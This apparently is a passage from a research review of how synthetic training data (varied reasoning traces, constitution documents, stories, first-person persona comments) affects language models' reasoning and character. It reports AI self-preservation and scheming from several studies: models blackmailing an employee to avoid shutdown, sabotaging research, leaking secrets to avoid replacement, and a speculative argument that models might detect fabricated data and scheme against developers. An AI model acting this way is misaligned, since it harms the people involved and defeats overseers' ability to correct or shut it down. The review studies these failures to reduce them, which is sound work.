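Some of the figures are also doubtful. In the third row of the table, the scores without personas match, on all four tests, those Huang and Guo give for the DeepSeek model before this training. If they are scores from before the training, the 27-point gain may be due to the traces rather than the personas. For the larger of the two Llama models, the four MATH-500 scores after training on OpenThoughts without personas are identical to those after training with irrelevant personas, which suggests a copying mistake. Chance also matters, since a score of 66% on 60 problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

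The study therefore shows that an irrelevant description can change a model's accuracy and the length of its reasoning, but it is weak evidence that noise helps. A better test would compare the personas with meaningless text of the same length and with one persona repeated for every question.

The experiment varied only the persona description in the prompt. The traces never reflected that description, so the training rewarded models for ignoring it. This could be a problem for a developer who later wants to set the assistant's character with a description, but Huang and Guo did not test how well the models could still adopt a described persona.

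### Selecting traces that take different routes

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, varied the traces themselves. They call the sequence of reasoning steps in a solution its route. In their most controlled experiment, a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote 246,022 solutions that passed an answer check, and all the training data came from this pool. The experiment worked as follows:

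1. A program split each solution into steps and used fixed rules to label every step as one of ten types, such as computation, verification or backtracking.
2. It turned the frequency and order of the steps, and the way they branched, into a vector.
3. For the varied dataset, it grouped similar vectors into clusters and, within each cluster, repeatedly added the solution farthest from those it had already chosen. For the uniform dataset, it took the solutions closest to the average for each subject area.
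4. Two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter base model went through SFT, one on each dataset, followed by identical RL.

The researchers repeated this with datasets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions and measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over ten sets of competition mathematics problems. The model trained on varied routes scored 3.39 to 6.17 points higher. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

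Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied routes give RL more to learn from. Their RL method compares eight attempts at the same problem and learns nothing from the rewards if all eight succeed or all eight fail. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This chance is about 8% when p is 0.01 and 57% when p is 0.1. Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how often they get mixed results. For example, at 50% accuracy, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest gets no mixed results, while one that solves each problem half the time gets them on 99% of problems.

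In a related experiment with Olmo 3, the model trained on varied routes had mixed results on 35 of 64 problems before RL, even though its average accuracy was slightly lower. The model trained on uniform routes had mixed results on 30, and the model before SFT on 33. This fits the explanation, but the differences are small, and nobody has shown that they caused the later gains.

The comparison probably exaggerates what a developer would gain in practice, because the uniform dataset is deliberately narrow. The researchers matched the two datasets only on size and mix of subjects, so the datasets could contain different problems. The method also beat random selection and several other selection methods on three public collections of traces, with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%.

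This experiment comes closest to varying only the solution method. Because one model wrote everything, tone and persona probably changed little, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors can also reflect wording. They found a large difference on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a program can replay the moves a solution describes. The model solved 53.6% of the boards within 64 attempts after training on varied routes, compared with 31.4% after training on uniform ones.

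Other research also supports using varied solutions. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that selecting traces for difficulty and varied strategies works better than random selection. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compared 100 problems that had three different solutions each with 300 problems that had one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the smaller set of problems gave better results, and the advantage remained after RL.

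Variety in the problems may matter less. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) changed the number of distinct problems while keeping the number of traces fixed, and concluded that their variety was not the main limit on what a model learned. In one of Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, replacing one source model with twelve added about 18 points, while increasing the number of puzzle types from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4. As with Schaffelder and Gatt's source models, the 18-point gain may not come from variety alone. These results may not apply to character training, where a developer usually wants similar conduct in many situations.

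### Societies of thought

Reasoning models' traces are often interrupted by remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these models reason well because they simulate a debate between voices with different personalities and expertise. Their evidence is partly descriptive and partly causal, and the causal evidence supports a narrower claim.

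In the descriptive part, which covers 8,262 problems, an LLM judge counted conversational behaviours in the traces of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and of ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained repeated questions and answers more often than those of its non-reasoning counterpart, by 35 percentage points after adjusting for length. The judge also divided each trace into voices and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one. The voices in the reasoning models' traces differed from one another more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in the chat models' traces, but less in conscientiousness.

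To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four. The judge can therefore separate real speakers, but it could also divide one person's changes of mind into several voices, so this test doesn't show that a model's trace contains distinct characters.

In the first causal experiment, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and chose a feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They amplified this feature while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

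Amplifying the feature therefore improved performance on this task. It also made the model check its work much more often and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. The experiment cannot show that this wider range raised accuracy, because the extra checking alone may explain the improvement.

In their second causal experiment, Kim and colleagues had a language model solve 600 puzzles both as monologues and as dialogues between two to four characters with different personalities and expertise. They used SFT to train one copy of a small Qwen model on the monologues and another on the dialogues, then trained both with the same RL. After 40 steps of RL, the copy trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the test puzzles, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. With a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model that skipped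 SFT eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so for that model the main benefit was faster learning.

This is causal evidence for the dialogue format in small models. But the dialogues differed from the monologues in tone and persona, and probably in method, because the characters questioned and corrected each other. To isolate the effect of persona, researchers would need to compare these dialogues with ones in which all the characters have the same description. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy, not the persona of the final answers, and a model that reasons in dialogue could still answer the user in one consistent voice.

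## Claude: varied dilemmas, documents and stories to teach a character

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a model handled a moral dilemma well. A developer who wants to teach character has to decide what good conduct looks like and write examples of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests. The researchers compared several kinds of synthetic text, from transcripts that closely resemble the tests to stories that have little in common with them.

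The tests are honeypot evaluations, staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known one, the model handles email for a company. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down with his superiors' approval, and other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair. According to a shorter version of the post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

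### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the blackmail might have been a side effect of training for skills such as coding. They favour the third explanation, that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations without tools, while in the honeypots the model uses tools and acts on its own. They propose that in situations with little safety data, a model behaves as it learned to in pretraining. In their account, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly.

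In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was high even with the name Claude. The character learned in safety training therefore seems partly tied to the name. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary chat training reduced misbehaviour.

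Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, and misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. In another experiment, misbehaviour fell during RL even in a model that had received none of the new data. Kutasov and colleagues see this as evidence against the first two explanations. But the scaled-down run focused on safety data and the RL rewarded harmlessness, so neither experiment could show whether training for skills adds to the problem.

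The stories are also weak evidence about what causes blackmail, since they might reduce it whatever the cause. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that SFT made all of their models blackmail more often, including a control model that had seen no special documents. Post-training can therefore contribute to blackmail, at least in another developer's model.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

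Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The model responded to these scenarios, and an LLM judge kept only the responses that didn't take the unethical option.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots after SFT on different datasets. The model had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the honeypots, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

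| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists and reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations removed only a third of the misbehaviour. One reason may be that the model was trained on its own responses. It already behaved well most of the time, so many of the examples taught it little. Selecting responses with the scoring model from Anthropic's preference tuning worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the scoring model was bad at rating behaviour in such situations.

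The researchers got much better results by changing how the model wrote its responses. They added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and removed it before training on the responses. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. If a rule seemed unjust, the model should argue openly for changing it but leave the decision to humans.

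Two published excerpts show the difference. Without the instruction, a model that inspects ships' propellers weighs its goals at length, then refuses to sabotage a competitor in a single sentence. With the instruction, a model in another scenario explains that altering performance data would be falsification, then plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

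The persona selection model suggests one reason explanations might help. Suppose a principled character and one that merely avoids trouble start with equal weight. If the principled character would give a bare refusal 90% of the time and the other would 60% of the time, one such refusal raises the principled character's weight from 50% to 60%. If they would give a careful ethical explanation 80% and 5% of the time respectively, one explanation raises it from 50% to 94%.

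However, besides adding reasons, the temporary instruction told the model what to value, and training may have taught the model to act as if that instruction were still there. A direct test would be to train one model on these responses and another on the same responses without the reasoning.

Other research gives less support to the idea that reasons are what matter. Cho and colleagues added explicit reasoning to some of their training documents and found mostly no effect or a temporary one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little difference between teaching a small model rules alone and teaching it the same rules with reasons.

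Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on good behaviour that followed a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They say that this unusual pairing reduces misbehaviour more, because such a prompt would otherwise make misbehaviour more likely.

#### Moving the dilemma to the user

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. In a published example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and asks what caused an earlier outage. It suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse and leaving riskier ones to people.

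Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. The post's introduction describes this result as zero. Anthropic generated the data as follows:

1. Claude reads the constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It lists principles relevant to the problem, which is an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its interests.
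2. For each principle, it invents types of prompt, and for each type it writes a scenario that would test the principle.
3. It turns the scenario into a system prompt and a user message.
4. It reads a trial response and rewrites the prompt to make it more realistic and less like the others.
5. The model answers the new prompt with a relevant part of the constitution in a temporary system prompt.
6. A new instance of Claude compares the answer with the constitution and rewrites it to agree more closely.

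According to the detailed guidance for the fourth step, too many system prompts began with "You are", and some claimed the model had tools or information it visibly lacked. User messages too often opened with "Hi there", introduced the writer by name, or gave more background than a real person would. The guidance recommended shorter, less organised messages but praised the wide range of roles. The cybersecurity example, which Anthropic chose at random, still has a user message of four orderly paragraphs with plenty of background.

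Discouraging one stock phrase can also let another become common. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used similar guidance with a newer Claude model and found that 33.6% of their system prompts opened with "Deployment context:", a label from their own template. They removed most of those examples from the data.

Kutasov and colleagues left out one step at a time to see which mattered. Misbehaviour was 1% with every step included, 2% without the rewriting of prompts, and 19% without the final rewriting of responses. The difference between 1% and 2% could be chance. They describe the final rewrite as a 19-fold reduction in misbehaviour. That ratio is imprecise because 1% is so close to zero, but the 18-point difference is large.

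Without the final rewrite, the advice data (19%) did little better than no extra training (22%), even though its situations were just as unlike the tests. Unfamiliar situations alone did not produce the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues did not report applying the same rewrite to the honeypot-like responses, so the advice data's 28-fold saving in tokens reflects both different situations and better responses.

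Rewriting the prompts was the step aimed most directly at variety, and it made no measurable difference. But the model already misbehaved only 1% of the time, which left little room to improve, so the test could easily have missed a benefit.

#### Beyond the original honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues also tested the models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. Training on data that closely resembles a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

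Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorts to blackmail in the original test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

An outside evaluation is consistent with this. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a collection of dilemmas for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasoning in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this gap what the advice data contributed.

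Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalisation, given its training data. The scenarios have also been public for some time. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that current models from several developers refuse the published scenarios it tried, although it ran each only a few times. It calls for harder and less public scenarios.

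### Documents about the constitution

If giving reasons helps, a fuller account of Claude's character might help more. Kutasov and colleagues therefore used SDF to train base models on documents about the constitution, then ran SFT on a small set of general chats.

Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with chat data by converting each document into a user's question and an answer containing the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and hallucinated less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar claims in an assistant's answers may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

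Anthropic generated most kinds of document by branching from broad categories to specific ones. For text that imitates the web, the process was:

1. Claude lists about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into subtypes, giving several thousand in total. One example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about progress in AI.
3. It drafts documents for each subtype with the constitution in view, often writing several in one context so that it can see the earlier ones.
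4. A new instance of Claude lists each draft's departures from the constitution and rewrites it.
5. Claude scores the results for consistency with the constitution, and Anthropic discards the weaker ones.

The first two steps spread the documents over many formats before Claude writes them. Having Claude write several documents in one context should also reduce repetition, since models in NoveltyBench gave more varied answers when they could see their earlier ones. These measures matter because the categories alone do not provide enough variety. With 5,000 subtypes, a 300-million-token corpus would need 60,000 tokens from each, enough for dozens of similar documents.

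The instructions at every step call for varied tones. Some documents should criticise the constitution or treat it neutrally, and some should be off topic, such as fiction that shows an AI behaving well but never mentions the constitution. But whenever a document quotes Claude, the quotation must agree fully with the constitution. The pipeline therefore varies the wording, the format and other people's opinions while keeping Claude's character fixed. The selection hypothesis implies that this combination should work well, but Kutasov and colleagues did not compare it with a corpus of uniformly favourable documents.

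The instructions also forbid seven common names: Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. Claude should use more memorable names instead, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that such bans can lead models to favour invented names. The instructions also forbid dates, authors, links and named experts, because invented ones would teach the model false facts. Leaving these details out makes the documents atypical of the web, where they are common, and a model might learn to recognise the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not report testing whether this happens.

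Kutasov and colleagues found that documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, like a student's report on a country's constitution, worked better than those that asserted links between the constitution's parts. They believe that the variety of formats contributed, but the kinds of document also differed in content.

#### Results

A large set of documents that emphasized positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. According to an appendix, more than 300 million tokens of documents that included some stories reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate kept falling as the datasets grew, up to 350 million tokens. The smaller datasets were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of this trend, though Kutasov and colleagues expect the effect to be small.

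A model could also memorise the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixes of documents. Those that remembered the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. This suggests that the models learned more than the text, but it does not show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour, since a larger dataset could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

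Other groups have since obtained gains from training on documents. Cho and colleagues trained 120-billion-parameter models on a 394-million-token corpus they built from Claude's constitution. The models' blackmail rate was about 18 percentage points lower than the control's, even after SFT and further training on unrelated mathematics. The models were also better at first at resisting pressure over two turns of conversation, but this advantage disappeared after SFT. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the benefits of documents and SFT often add up. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studies how documents change what a model learns from later examples.

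#### Claude's beliefs and the model's own

Kutasov and colleagues found that a trained model answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. They interpret this as a sign that the model still does not fully identify with the Claude persona. The difference remained when the SFT data included good answers based on the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5.

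The form of the documents may be one cause. The instructions for rewriting them require a third party's point of view, so a large part of the corpus describes someone called Claude. A model can learn these descriptions as it learns facts about a historical figure, without applying them to itself. Comparing these documents with first-person ones would test this explanation, but Kutasov and colleagues leave that comparison to future research.

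### Stories

Fiction can describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. A base model wrote the first stories, the 14 million tokens mentioned earlier. Its prompt contained the constitution and presented what followed as a story Claude had written about a superintelligent AI. Springer and colleagues found that base models write more varied stories than instruction-tuned ones, but Kutasov and colleagues do not say whether this influenced their choice.

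Later stories were meant to show an AI with good mental health. The character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its inner experience. Many of the stories are about ordinary conversations with users, and none specifically target the honeypot scenarios. Since models learn about characters mostly from text about people, Kutasov and colleagues hoped that the Assistant would generalise as a psychologically healthy person might.

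Adding about 12,000 of these stories, or 30 million tokens, to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. If the documents alone left a rate of 30%, the stories would lower it to 10–23%. Some of this gain may come from the larger dataset rather than the fiction, because Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with another 30 million tokens of ordinary documents.

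They are unsure which features of the stories matter. They think the focus on psychological health is important, but any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work equally well. To find out, they could compare these stories with others about an equally ethical AI whose inner life isn't described.

OpenAI's results suggest that even the AI's good conduct may be only part of the explanation. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on as many about AIs that choose badly. After reasoning training, both did better on a blackmail test than a copy trained on neither set, and the copy trained on good examples did best. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. It also notes that the documents might have made the model better at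 recognising tests, which the experiment did not control for.

#### Whether the gains survive RL

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether RL would undo the effects of documents and SFT. They trained four versions of a small Claude model, one with only general SFT and the other three on documents about the constitution followed by different kinds of SFT. They then trained all four with RL in environments that reward harmlessness. The versions that behaved better before RL still behaved better after it, so the training stages seem to complement one another.

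This RL rewarded the same sort of conduct that the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their data would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged cheating. In an experiment from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a few conflicting examples were enough to override the documents. A model trained on 190 million tokens about a charter followed it 90% of the time, but only 13% of the time when 2% of its later examples favoured profit instead.

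### Whether variety itself helped

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that data quality and diversity are both crucial, but most of their comparisons change several things at once. The advice data differs from the honeypot-like data in its situations, responses and size. The documents and stories add new content as well as new formats.

Only one experiment varies diversity directly, and it uses RL. The original environments cover many topics, but most contain only a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a brief system prompt or none. For the more diverse version, Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message unchanged but added tools the model could call, none of them useful for the request, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

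The model improved faster on the honeypots when the training mix included these environments. The effect was small but significant according to the results section, but according to the introduction the new environments substantially reduced misbehaviour. Faster improvement is useful, but it does not by itself mean the model would end up better behaved after longer training.

The topics and the users' requests stayed the same, so the result supports varying the setting in which a request appears. But the additions also made the training more like the tests, since the honeypots involve tools and detailed system prompts, and that similarity alone could explain the gain. The new system prompts may also have made the task harder by giving the model an excuse to misbehave. A better control would add the same few tools and one equally difficult system prompt to every environment. If varied additions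 still worked better, variety would be the likely reason.

Lowet and Kurzeja used Claude Opus 5 to generate two corpora, each with about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories and about 45 million tokens. One was based on Claude's constitution. The other, a control, was based on an invented handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. The corpora were about equally diverse. In the stories, for example, 71% of four-word sequences were distinct in the constitution corpus and 77% in the control.

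Lowet and Kurzeja used each corpus to train small sets of additional parameters for a 4-billion-parameter model. The constitution corpus made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and nearly eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in tests with tools. The control corpus made jailbreaks more successful.

Varied, well-written text without the relevant values was therefore not enough to improve the small model's behaviour. The experiment does not show whether a less varied corpus about the constitution would have worked as well. To find out, a developer would need a test like Springer and colleagues' experiment with story topics. One dataset would be based on five kinds of dilemma and another on fifty, with the same number of tokens and the same method of rewriting responses. The developer would then compare the resulting models in situations unlike those in either dataset.

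## Writing a persona into documents before chat training

Anthropic's models behaved better when they were trained on documents about Claude's constitution before chat training. Three experiments with smaller or open models help separate the possible reasons. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied how the documents portrayed the behaviour of AI systems. Li and colleagues, in their work on model spec midtraining, varied the values the documents gave as the reason for a behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* varied when the intended persona first appeared in training.

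| | Tice and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 8 billion and 32 billion | 1.7 billion and 3 billion |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the data | 41 million tokens for the 32-billion-parameter models | 2.7 billion tokens for the larger model, about 0.5% of the data |
| Main comparison | Well-behaved or misbehaving AIs | Different reasons for the same behaviour | Early or late exposure to the persona |
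| Controls | No added documents; text about AI filtered out | The same chats without the documents | No added text; harmful text filtered out |
| Later training | SFT and preference tuning | SFT | SFT, then chemistry lessons in one test |

### Good and bad AIs in the training text

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models sometimes imitate the badly behaved AIs in their pretraining text, which is called self-fulfilling misalignment. To test this, Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions that each offer an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

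For 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote documents about an AI facing a similar choice. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents included research papers, news articles, film plots and other genres. Their wording and format therefore varied far more than the situations they described, and the AI's conduct did not vary within each set. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

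The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining and midtraining data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped even on questions no document had covered, but bad examples made no difference on those questions. Filtering flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data but helped less than adding good examples.

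Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and preference tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that both kinds of document help by making AI misbehaviour more prominent to a model.

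Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as including them from the beginning. With 500 million tokens of good examples added in a short extra stage after midtraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as much synthetic text was spread throughout. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once and used no RL. The OpenAI experiment described in the previous section used the same documents under more demanding conditions, with 340 million tokens of either kind, a model about the size of o4-mini, and RL for reasoning. On the original questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests in ordinary chat, good and bad examples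 led to similar scores, and on tests of AI agents, neither led to scores significantly different from those of models trained without the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and says that more tokens or earlier exposure might work better. For now, the large effect that Tice and colleagues found is well supported only for questions resembling the documents.

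### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later chats. An assistant's conduct in a set of examples usually fits several explanations, and the examples alone don't say which one the model should carry into new situations. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with preferences about cheese:

1. They wrote two specifications for an assistant that prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One explains the preferences by a liking for affordable, accessible things and the other by a liking for American things.
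2. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on varied documents discussing the first specification, and another copy on documents discussing the second.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same chats, in which the assistant states its preferences about cheese.
4. They asked both copies about other subjects.

The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. Since both were trained on identical chats, the difference must come from the documents. The chats also had an effect, because models trained on the documents but given only general chat training showed the values less strongly.

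The selection hypothesis would explain why the two stages work together. Suppose that training on documents about affordability leaves a model with 40% of its weight on a thrifty character, 4% on a patriotic one and 56% on one with no opinion about cheese. The first two would state the preferences in the chats 90% of the time and the third 50% of the time. After ten examples, the weights would be about 91%, 9% and less than 1%. The chats nearly eliminate the third character but leave the other two at the ten-to-one ratio set by the documents.

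Li and colleagues also tried the method on misbehaviour by AI agents. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about this specification, then used SFT on simple one-turn conversations. They tested the models in much more complex scenarios, similar to Anthropic's blackmail test, where a model could leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

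Documents and SFT together reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. SFT with written-out reasoning but no documents reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With the documents, Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times fewer chat examples to reach similar results, depending on the model and the kind of SFT. But on Qwen3, SFT with reasoning caught up without documents when given enough examples, so the documents may reduce the number of chat examples needed without improving the best achievable result.

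The evidence in the previous section was mixed on whether reasons matter. Li and colleagues started from five rules and added either an explanation of the values behind each rule or a longer list of detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

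### An assistant that comments on the web

The documents in these two experiments mostly describe an AI from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* instead adds text in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining data. A language model read the first part of a web document together with a constitution and wrote a first-person comment on that part of the document. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and the researchers inserted each one into its document after a special marker. The same marker later opened the assistant's turns in chat.

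The annotations cover 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total, including every document that a classifier rated harmful and a random sample of harmless ones. The persona therefore appears across the wide range of situations found on the web, but always in the same kind of brief comment and with the same values.

One model read the comments throughout pretraining and another read the same comments only near the end, so both learned to predict the same tokens in a different order. At the larger model size, after identical SFT, the model with early exposure chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model with late exposure, and 18 points less often than a model trained without the comments. With a smaller model and a fifth as much pretraining data, the gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. Late exposure improved resistance to jailbreaks at least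 as much as early exposure did.

These results appear to contradict those of Tice and colleagues, who found that late documents did nearly as well. But their documents closely matched the test questions, while the comments on web text never addressed the dilemmas in the test. Models may be able to learn specific conduct late but need longer exposure to learn broad values. The studies also differed in model size and the form of the synthetic text, so this explanation needs its own experiment.

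#### Which features of the comments mattered

The researchers changed one feature at a time in the smaller model. Restricting the comments to only harmful or only harmless documents weakened both adherence to the constitution and resistance to jailbreaks. This supports showing a persona in varied situations. Moving every comment to the end of its document clearly lowered adherence to the constitution, though it slightly improved choices in the dilemmas.

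Third-person comments did little better on the constitution test than no comments at all. This result is relevant to the gap Kutasov and colleagues found between a model's answers about Claude's views and its answers about its own, because describing a character from outside may not be enough to make a model adopt it. But the SFT responses also contained first-person reflections, so first-person comments had the advantage of matching the later training.

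Early exposure improved choices in the dilemmas only when the SFT responses expressed the same persona. Ordinary answers to the same prompts did not produce the improvement. The researchers call this persona binding. In another test, they removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early exposure still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full SFT, while the model without comments never cited it. Some of what the assistant said about its values therefore came from pretraining.

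#### Whether the persona lasts

Further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons weakened the values of every model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, although the models with early exposure stayed ahead of the others. It weakened refusals more, raising the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

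Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report a less durable result in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. The advantage from training on their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. They suggest that developers may need to take explicit steps to preserve values taught this way. Google DeepMind also had difficulties with midtraining, which the next section covers.

The evidence for early training has other limits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used models so small that it compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging free responses, and none of the models went through RL. The paper concludes that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining, but this is too strong because the experiment tried only modest amounts of SFT.

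### The argument from detectable fabrication

The author of *Alignment pretraining could backfire* accepts that these methods can work on moderately capable models but worries about what happens as models learn more about their own situation. The author calls the argument speculative. It goes as follows:

1. A capable model can recognise synthetic documents. Models are good at inferring where a text comes from, and nothing else in the training data refers to the stories and events in these documents.
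2. Models can learn to treat reliable and unreliable text differently, so they may not absorb a fabricated document as they would a real one.
3. A model that can reflect on its own training will notice the mass of fabricated text and the gaps where developers removed real text. Its personality has to be compatible with what it has noticed.
4. Pretraining offers a character that fits. In many stories, parents or rulers hide the truth about the world, and a child discovers the deception and rebels. *The Matrix* has a similar plot.

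The resulting assistant would distrust its developers and might scheme against them. Under the selection hypothesis, a story about an honest AI would then be evidence that the developers are dishonest rather than evidence that the Assistant is honest.

#### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for the second step. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random tags, one for definitions that always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data and the other for definitions that never did.

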